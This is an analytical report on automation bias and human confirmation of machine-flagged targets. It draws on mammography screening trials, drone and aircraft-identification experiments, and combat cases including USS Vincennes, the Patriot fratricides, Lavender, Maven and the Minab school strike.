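| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the true difference could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. This range excludes an increase of more than 20%, as the trial's test required. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but not whether it was better. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

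In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every examination, and the AI was used to decide which ones a second radiologist should also read. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the human check reduced errors.

The score works as a handover threshold, so cancers that fall below it don't get a second reader. In the study of different versions, the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so about one in eight would have gone to a single reader. A newer version raised the figure to 93.5%, but both versions gave a score of 10 to only about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. A software update can therefore change which cases get a second reader without flagging more of the interval cancers.

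Another design lets the machine add cases that people missed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had picked it out. This worked better than conventional reading. In the drone case, the operator would search the video separately, and the detector would raise anything the operator passed over. This would take far more of the operator's time than answering flags.

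### Why screening is not like targeting

A "yes" in breast screening leads to more tests. In MASAI, about 15 women per 1,000 in the AI-supported group had a false alarm and 6.4 had cancer, so roughly seven in ten of the women called back did not have cancer. A screening programme can work well at that rate because the follow-up tests correct the errors. The same error rate among approved drone attacks would be disastrous because no later step can undo an attack, so the operator's approval has to be much more reliable.

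Doctors in screening programmes also learn when they wrongly cleared a patient. If a woman develops cancer within two years of a mammogram that looked normal, they count it as a miss. A drone team can sometimes inspect what the drone hit, but it seldom learns whether the objects the drone flew past were targets. Without that information, nobody can set the threshold as CoDoC does or measure how many targets the operator wrongly rejected.

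Radiologists can usually take more time over a doubtful case and discuss it with a colleague. An enemy who learns what the detector looks for can also hide launchers or build decoys, whereas tumours don't adapt to the software. The medical results are good evidence that a machine can direct human attention well when people know the outcomes and can correct mistakes, but much weaker evidence that a quick confirmation will prevent wrong attacks.

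### What people do when the machine is wrong

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no prompt came. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because a machine gave it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested people in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they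 did not know its advice was random.

| | University laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy fell because most of the participants' first answers were right, so a robot that disagreed at random was usually wrong when it disagreed. The participants seem to have taken the task seriously, since they were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

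The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants followed a robot in the room about as readily as one on a screen, and online they changed their answers in 65% of disagreements even when the adviser was a plain machine that displayed text. Participants who changed their answers had been less sure of their first answer (about 50 on a scale of 100) than those who kept it (about 66).

Deferring to the robot was somewhat reasonable. The online participants rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and people should often defer to an adviser they believe is better. Their mistake was believing that the robot was better, which nothing in its performance supported. They also couldn't check their answers, because the symbol had disappeared and nobody told them whether they had been right. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures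 and call for tests with trained personnel. The experiment shows how people behave when they are unsure and have no other evidence, and an operator with a blurred picture may be in a similar position.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task in which participants could check the evidence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as wing shape. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer, which they did 23% of the time.

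How often people changed their answer after an AI's advice varied with how much they knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed it about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the 25% peak as overconfidence among people who have learned a little. However, changing an answer is not an error in itself, and many participants had good reason to want advice, since they had got only 2.65 of 5 practice rounds right on average, little better than guessing.

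Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In the easier rounds, where participants could see every feature they needed, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

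The cadets also changed their answers more often after hearing from an adviser that had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than from one that was still in testing (4.6%). The level of testing made almost no difference to the public. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI mattered little to the cadets, which suggests that they responded to the evidence of reliability.

This is encouraging, but military training may not be the cause. During practice, before receiving any advice, the cadets answered 77% correctly, compared with 52% for the public. They also knew more about AI and took part three years later. The adjusted estimates allow for some of these differences, but they can't separate the effect of military training from that of other differences between the groups. The cadets were also students answering a survey, and the experiment did not test errors of omission.

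Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably too high, because only about half of the advice was correct, and people would have had to reject about nine in ten correct suggestions. The total number of trials also roughly matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so the count may include people who already agreed with the advice and had no answer to change.

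People may be more sceptical when the machine's advice is openly moral. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of a military dilemma, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Several participants wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following the robot blindly. But these are self-reports, and people may not know when advice has swayed them. A detector's flag also looks like a technical finding, so it may not prompt the same doubts.

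Expertise helps, though less than one might hope. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
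|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted the AI's wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong. The AI was simulated and made errors far more often than systems in clinical use, so the figures do not predict how often real patients receive a wrong result.

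People can also be misled when an AI fails to flag something. In another study that Sánchez reviews, 10 British radiologists read 60 examinations with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without its prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many errors. If the drone operator were affected in the same way, someone watching the video would spot about four of the detector's 10 missed targets, instead of the seven they would have spotted unaided.

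### What makes checking worse

Time pressure limits how much evidence an operator can examine, and the operator may not be able to review all 180 flags in an hour. A careful operator who spends 30 seconds on each flag answers 120 an hour, of which 60 are wrong, and approves 12 wrong attacks. If the operator hurries to finish all 180 at 20 seconds each and therefore rejects only half of the wrong ones, the number of wrong attacks rises to 45. The hurried operator also attacks 81 real targets instead of 54, so a commander who counts only those would see an improvement. With penalties of 50 and 5, however, the loss rises from 830 to 2,345 units an hour, so it would be better to let some flags lapse than to rush through them all.

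People also rely more on advice when cases are hard. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often when they had less time or more of the aircraft was hidden. Hard cases are also the ones a confidence threshold sends to the operator.

Rare errors are harder to catch, partly because relying on a system usually gives the right result. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. On the empty road, an operator who approved every flag without looking would be right about 99% of the time, more often than the careful operator. A supervisor who looked only at that record would have no reason to suspect that the operator had stopped checking.

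The operator's view also depends on what the screen shows. If it shows only the detector's picture, cropped around the object and labelled "launcher", the operator has little chance of noticing the farmyard beside the object. Even an accurate explanation of the detector's reasoning may describe only the misleading features.

An operator's judgment can also become less independent of the machine with use. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took the AI away. These errors did not decrease as people continued alone, and the bias spread to ambiguous cases, which suggests that people had learned the machine's way of classifying. An operator who has seen thousands of the detector's flags may have learned from them what a launcher looks like, and may therefore repeat the detector's mistakes.

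### Judging before seeing the answer

One remedy is to have the operator decide before seeing the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving the operator time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task.

However, participants in the drone simulation gave their own answer first, with as much time as they wanted, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. A first judgement is of little use if the person then abandons it, so the software should record it and treat a disagreement as a reason for further checks, instead of inviting the operator to change a "no" to a "yes". In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model also reasoned less accurately, even though they could choose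 when to consult it.

Even with the label hidden, the operator can tell that the detector flagged each picture, because the queue contains only flagged pictures. To prevent this, a designer would have to mix in unflagged objects. Adding 60 an hour would take another 30 minutes of the operator's time. If the software chose them at random from the 820 unflagged objects, they would include on average fewer than one of the 10 missed targets. Choosing objects that the detector had almost flagged would probably recover more.

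### Separate evidence

An operator can avoid repeating the detector's mistakes by using evidence that the detector did not use. In the earlier example, the operator approves 57 wrong attacks because 60 of the wrong flags are lookalikes. If a map shows that 40 of those 60 are on working farms, and the operator now rejects 90% of the objects on farms, the number of wrong attacks falls to 25, with no change to the detector or the operator's eyesight.

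The map also leads the operator to reject more real targets. If 10 of the 90 real targets that the detector flags are hidden on farms, the operator will reject nine of those with the map, compared with one without it. An enemy who learned about the map would park more launchers on farms. The map is still a large improvement at the penalties assumed here, because 32 fewer wrong attacks outweigh eight more misses.

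Reviews that Kahn and colleagues cite support this approach. The most effective designs get people to verify the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

### Planted test cases

A supervisor could also add pictures with known answers to the queue. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment worked in much the same way, and it revealed a weakness that would hardly show up in routine records, where wrong suggestions are rarer and the correct answer is often not known until much later.

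Suppose software adds 10 known non-targets an hour, which the operator can review in five minutes. The careful operator would reject about eight of them and the trusting operator about two, so one hour would usually be enough to tell them apart. But a supervisor would need about 140 test cases, or 14 hours of work, to distinguish an operator who rejects 80% of wrong flags from one who has slipped to 70%.

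The planted pictures must resemble the detector's real mistakes, or operators will learn to recognise them. The software must also prevent a "yes" to a planted picture from launching anything. Planting pictures should make wrong flags less rare, which may keep operators alert, but a test that measures attention doesn't necessarily improve it. The planted pictures also cover only known mistakes.

### Training

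The West Point results are compatible with a benefit from training, and the radiologists' results with a benefit from experience. The trial with deliberately wrong suggestions tested training more directly. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet the wrong suggestions still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have made the doctors less likely to be misled without eliminating the problem.

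The content of training probably matters more than its length. Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance peaked among people with a little background. If learning caused that peak, a general introduction might even increase reliance. Operators need to know which objects their detector gets wrong and to practise rejecting its mistakes. Training also has to preserve the operator's own skill. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 doctors in which the share of colonoscopies without AI that detected precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. The study was a before-and-after comparison over six months, so other changes could explain the fall.

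### A second person

Screening programmes have long relied on second readers. In German mammography screening, for instance, two radiologists must read the images independently and confer where necessary, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Each radiologist reads hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer.

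If two careful drone operators had to approve every attack and their errors were independent, wrong attacks would fall from 18 an hour to about 4, and targets attacked would fall from 81 to 73. But if both saw the same pictures of the 60 lookalikes, the second operator might reduce wrong attacks only from 57 to about 54, by catching the few ordinary objects the first let through.

The second operator should therefore have different evidence and should not see the first one's answer. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice misled doctors to a similar extent whether they thought it came from a human expert or an AI. Seeing a colleague's "yes" could bias the second operator just as the detector's label biases the first.

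Two checks also take more time. If the second operator reviews only the 99 flags that the first careful operator approves, the checks take about 140 minutes of work an hour, which needs at least three people. MASAI suggests saving time by reserving the second person for cases where another look is most useful. For the drones, those might be objects near homes or hospitals and flags on which the detector and the first operator disagree, plus a random sample of the rest as an audit.

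## How has target confirmation worked in combat?

In the best-documented mistaken attacks with computer-assisted weapons, people had a chance to stop the attack and did not. These cases show how trained crews and staffs fail when the consequences are real, which the laboratory studies of automation bias could not test. They can't show how often human approval fails, because militaries investigate disasters far more closely than the occasions when an officer correctly refuses to approve an attack.

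### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and guided missiles to them. It did not propose the airliner as a target. It gave the crew the aircraft's position, speed and altitude, along with the code from its transponder (a device that identifies an aircraft to others), and left them to work out what it was. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's formal investigation in 1988, compared the ship's recordings with what crew members had reported:

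| | What crew members reported | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | A civilian code |
| Altitude | Descending towards the ship | Climbing throughout, to about 12,000 feet |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |

The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground. A sailor had set the device that reads the codes to the area around the airport and left it there as the airliner flew away. Once the crew expected an F-14, a key operator seems to have unknowingly made later readings fit an attack, which Fogarty called "scenario fulfillment". He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed.

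Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He relied on spoken reports, partly because the large screens in front of him did not show altitude. The crew had to call it up on a small readout and could only tell whether the aircraft was climbing by comparing one reading with the next. One officer said that it might be a commercial flight. But Rogers had reason to fear waiting too long. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Stark's crew had not fired back.

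The US military conducted the investigation itself, and its public report did not disclose that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, as journalists later showed. The recordings are still strong evidence about the identification, since they contradict the ship's own crew. Rogers had full authority to refuse and enough time for someone to read out the altitude twice. He approved the attack after hearing a wrong version of information that was correct in the ship's own systems.

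### Patriot, 2003

Unlike Aegis in this case, the ground-based air defence system Patriot itself misidentified an aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both people aboard. The system had displayed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply.

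The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported several causes in 2004. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a friendly jet could meet them. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for its communications equipment and had little access to wider information about friendly air traffic. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had not taught them enough about spotting false alarms.

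On 2 April, Patriot missiles also destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers from standby to ready so that they could fire if necessary. The officer apparently expected the battery to wait for confirmation, but it was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

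The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined these failures in its 2005 report on Patriot's performance. Patriot had done well against real missiles, engaging all nine ballistic missiles it was in a position to attack. But the system was largely automatic, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board thought this approach suited heavy missile attacks, but the war in Iraq was very different. During the main fighting, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles.

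With that mix, if Patriot misclassified only one friendly sortie in 10,000, it would report about four friendly aircraft as missiles for every nine real missiles. Several batteries might also see the same aircraft, so the number of chances for error was much higher. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

The Vincennes crew believed their own account of events over the system's correct data, whereas the Patriot crew believed their system's incorrect identification. Training crews to trust the system more might have saved Flight 655 but would not have saved the Tornado, and training them to trust it less could have the reverse effect. It would be better to teach crews to check a specific fact that could prove the current identification wrong, such as whether the "attacking" aircraft is actually descending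 or whether a friendly flight is due on that route. Crews can only do this if they can get that information easily, and in both cases they couldn't.

### Lavender in Gaza

Israeli officers choosing people to attack in Gaza usually had more time than an air defence crew, but they often spent only about 20 seconds on each person, according to an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine.

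Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that analysed surveillance data on people in Gaza. They said it scored each person from 1 to 100 on how likely he was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. Before Lavender, an officer had to go through a long process to establish that a person was a lawful target. Once it was in use, officers said, they had to treat its choice much like an order and did not have to examine the raw intelligence or the reasons for the score. Often they checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

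The officers said the army had approved this wide use after checking a sample of several hundred people by hand and finding the system about 90% accurate. The errors included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. If 10% of the 37,000 were misidentified, that would be 3,700 people. Checking a target's sex could reveal that a phone had passed from a militant to his sister, but not to his brother.

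Workload alone does not explain such a short check. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, a team of 13 people, which is small for a large army's intelligence service, could review them in about 12 weeks, working 40 hours a week.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

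Later reporting supports parts of +972's account. In April 2024, The Guardian described footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander explained how a machine-learning tool had helped find Hamas members during fighting in 2021. His account is hard to reconcile with a blanket denial, though he also said people made the decisions. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that Israel had loosened its rules at the start of the war to let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, and had adopted an unproven system for finding targets with AI on a vast scale. The military acknowledged its rules had changed but said it had followed the law.

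The figures of 20 seconds per approval and a 10% error rate are less secure. They rest mainly on Abraham's anonymous sources, and there are no published records of how long officers took or how many names they rejected. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" on each approval, but this repeats the claim without independently confirming it. If officers rejected far fewer than one name in ten while the system was wrong about one in ten, they caught few of its errors.

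### The Maven Smart System

Maven is the US military's main targeting software, made by the company Palantir. A target passes through it roughly as follows:

1. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted communications and other sources on one map. The journalist Katrina Manson counts more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026).
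2. Algorithms mark possible targets. In the version that Manson saw for Bloomberg in 2024, yellow outlines showed potential targets, and blue ones showed friendly forces or areas that US forces must not strike.
3. A person accepts or rejects the detection. If accepted, it moves into what the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called a "workflow" for leaders to consider, as Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.
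4. Maven identifies the unit best placed to attack and suggests how to do it, including the direction of attack and the munition, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.
5. Lawyers and other specialists may review the proposal, and a commander decides whether to attack.

Stanley said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Removing that work is useful, and it needn't reduce the scrutiny of each target. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed Maven for artillery through a series of exercises. CSET found that the corps matched the best artillery efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers.

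The best-known figures on approval come from Manson's Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024). An army targeting specialist estimated that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is an average of 45 seconds per target instead of 120. This is one user's estimate from before the war with Iran, not a measurement of how quickly staff approved strikes in that war. It also covers only his own step in the process, so others might give a target more attention before anyone fired at it.

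How the specialist used those 45 seconds is more worrying than the number itself. GZERO Media reports Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each object. Someone who can't see the reason for a flag has little to check it against, however long he has. That would be a problem even if the 45 seconds included as much time for checking as the earlier 120, as they might if most of the time saved had come from copying coordinates between systems. His "accept" could also bias the people at later stages, as a colleague's "yes" could bias a second drone operator.

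Manson also says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. At 80 an hour, signing off 5,000 targets would take 62.5 hours, or eight people on eight-hour shifts. At the old rate of 30 an hour, it would take 21 people. The slower check would need 13 more people, a small number for a force of this size, although it would be harder to find 13 who know the area and can question the intelligence.

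Processing a target also doesn't mean attacking it. According to Stanley, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is about 340 a day, far below the software's reported capacity. During those 38 days and the following months, the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 to more than 100,000, so many had little experience with the system.

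### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval compound.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation of the strike on an Iranian school. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until at least after the November 2026 midterm elections, while saying publicly that the inquiry was still under way. Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose investigation also appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill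 chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

According to these officials, the main targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. Satellite images showed that the school was fully separated from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

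It is unclear what the targeting staff saw. The New York Times found that they had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. But images from 2019 should have shown the new walls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing an analysis by The Washington Post, dates the school's separate entrances to 2015–16 and reports that a play area was visible by 2017. Either the images were older than reported, which would be a failure to update the evidence, or they showed signs of a school that nobody recognised, which would be a failure to examine the evidence.

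Officials told Bloomberg that there was less time to finalise targets because the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, whose reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had cut its own team from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site. The officials couldn't say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

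A more serious claim is that commanders received a warning and went ahead. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said senior officers had received messages that the old intelligence behind the target list needed rechecking. Two of the sources said commanders ignored the messages to avoid delay. The warning seems to have concerned the list in general, and the Pentagon has not confirmed the account. If the account is accurate, the commanders did not lack time to think of rechecking the intelligence, since they had already been told it was needed.

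Staff entered the site into the AI system Maven with its wrong label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes. The officials said some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

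Nothing in these accounts shows that an AI model mistook the school for a base. The wrong label was years old, and the software passed it on. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI was to blame, and that Claude helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if that is right, it does not show that Claude suggested the school.

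In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said AI was not the cause. Bloomberg's later account qualifies this, because misplaced confidence in software is a human error that would not have occurred without the software. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already found some anomalies. Such a tool could help, but it would still miss a note in a database it cannot access.

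Reuters reported in March that an initial military investigation had found US forces likely responsible for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. A base there would explain why the area was on a target list, but it would not make the school a lawful target.

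A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact, so the strike was not the result of a stray missile. It found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though a criminal conviction would require stronger proof.

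### What critics infer from Minab

In March, more than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it (letter quoted in Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). Speaking generally, Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. That may be true of Minab, but a commander could have followed the rules and approved the strike knowing only what was in the old record about the building.

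The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives that investigates human rights but cannot pass laws, discussed this problem on 16 September 2026 at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, and that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. Their testimony was expert argument and did not add an official finding about what happened in Minab.

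The argument only partly fits the reported facts. Speed probably mattered, since staff with more time might have looked for newer pictures. But the record had been wrong for years, and nobody had corrected it when there was no hurry. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, according to a report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station.

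*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 is an even closer comparison, and it shows that outdated records can lead humans to approve the wrong target without any AI. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had picked the wrong building and that military databases still had the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but they did not reach the people who could have stopped the attack.

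Maven may have increased how often such an error can get through. If one record in 1,000 is dangerously out of date and nobody checks, a staff that prepares 50 targets a day will mistakenly attack a site about once every 20 days, and a staff that prepares 1,000 will do so about once a day. These rates are invented, but they show why a military that prepares more targets also has to improve its records or its checks to keep the number of mistaken attacks from rising.

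### Time, evidence and authority to refuse

There was a human approval step in every one of these cases, although in the F/A-18 shootdown the automatic setting bypassed the last one. The information that might have prevented the error usually existed as well:

| Case | Time for the decision | Evidence that might have stopped it | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Altitude and civilian code in the ship's own system | Crew members reported them wrongly |
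| Patriot (Tornado) | About 1 minute | The wider picture of friendly aircraft | The battery lacked the communications equipment |
| Lavender, as officers described it | About 20 seconds | The intelligence behind each score | Officers did not have to look at it |
| Minab | Not known for the final approval | Newer images and the 2019 note | The images went unused or unrecognised, and the note was in a separate system |

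More time would have helped most with Lavender, where officers could have used it to read the intelligence. It would have helped the Patriot crew only if they could also have learned about friendly flights. Another minute might have made no difference on the Vincennes while the captain was hearing that the aircraft was diving towards him.

Authority to refuse varied too. Rogers and the Patriot crew could have held fire, but they believed they might die if that was a mistake. Officers who used Lavender could presumably have rejected a name, but under their instructions, approval was the normal result and required no reason. At Central Command, the civilian harm specialists did not have to be included in the process, so they could not object to a target if nobody showed it to them.

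The planners of the Minab strike could have delayed it for another check of the building, which would still have been there the next morning.

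## Do humans or machines make fewer targeting errors?

People approved nearly all of the mistaken attacks described above, but that doesn't show that machines would have done better in the same position. There seems to be no public test that compares humans and machines on the most important decision, whether to attack. The published measurements cover narrower tasks, and either humans or machines can do better, depending on the task and how the testers count errors.

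### What a fair comparison needs

A test comparing the search drones' detector with a human analyst should give both the same task, images and time limit. If the analyst has five minutes per image in the test but only 30 seconds in real use, the test will overstate how accurate the analyst is in real use.

The human and the machine should also be tested on sets with the same share of real targets. On a test set of 50 targets and 50 other objects, the detector would flag 45 targets and five other objects, so a tenth of its flags would be wrong, compared with half in the search area. If testers measured the detector in the search area and an equally good analyst on the test set, they would wrongly conclude that the detector's flags were five times as likely to be wrong as the analyst's.

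Testers also need to count false alarms and misses separately. In this invented comparison, the analyst finds more of the 100 targets, but also flags more of the 900 other objects:

| | Targets missed | Other objects flagged | Loss with the drones' penalties | Loss with the ship's penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 16 | 90 | 4,580 | 8,450 |
| Machine | 40 | 9 | 650 | 20,045 |

The machine is much better under the drones' penalties (50 for a wrong attack and 5 for a missed target), while the analyst is much better under the ship's (5 for a wasted shot and 500 for a missed missile). Either could also trade misses for false alarms by becoming more or less cautious, so comparing their misses at the same rate of false alarms is more informative.

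Tests should put both humans and machines in conditions that resemble real use. A rested analyst in an office is a poor substitute for a soldier who has been fighting all night, and clear pictures of undamaged tanks are a poor test for a detector that will be used on burnt-out ones in the snow.

### Recognising an object and judging an attack

A detector identifies an object. A commander also has to judge whether it is a lawful target, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Knowing that an object is a warship helps a lot in judging whether it is a lawful target, but knowing that it is a car or a man with a rifle helps much less.

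In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound in Syria of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, one of the men in the vehicle, later said that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

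In a recognition test, this would count as a success for the machine, because there was a vehicle and the people had missed it. If Barakat's account is right, the attack was still a terrible mistake. The software's better detection made that mistake possible, because people would not have attacked a car they hadn't noticed.

Frank Whitworth, the director of the US agency that develops Maven's image-recognition models, told Defense One in 2025 that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants requires "layers" of data. A good score on pictures of vehicles is therefore weak evidence that a system would be good at deciding whom to attack.

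### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known argument that machines could behave better than soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he gave several reasons:

- A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. A soldier who waits for certainty may die.
- It has no fear, anger or desire for revenge.
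- It can have better sensors than a person, and can combine information from more sources before it fires.
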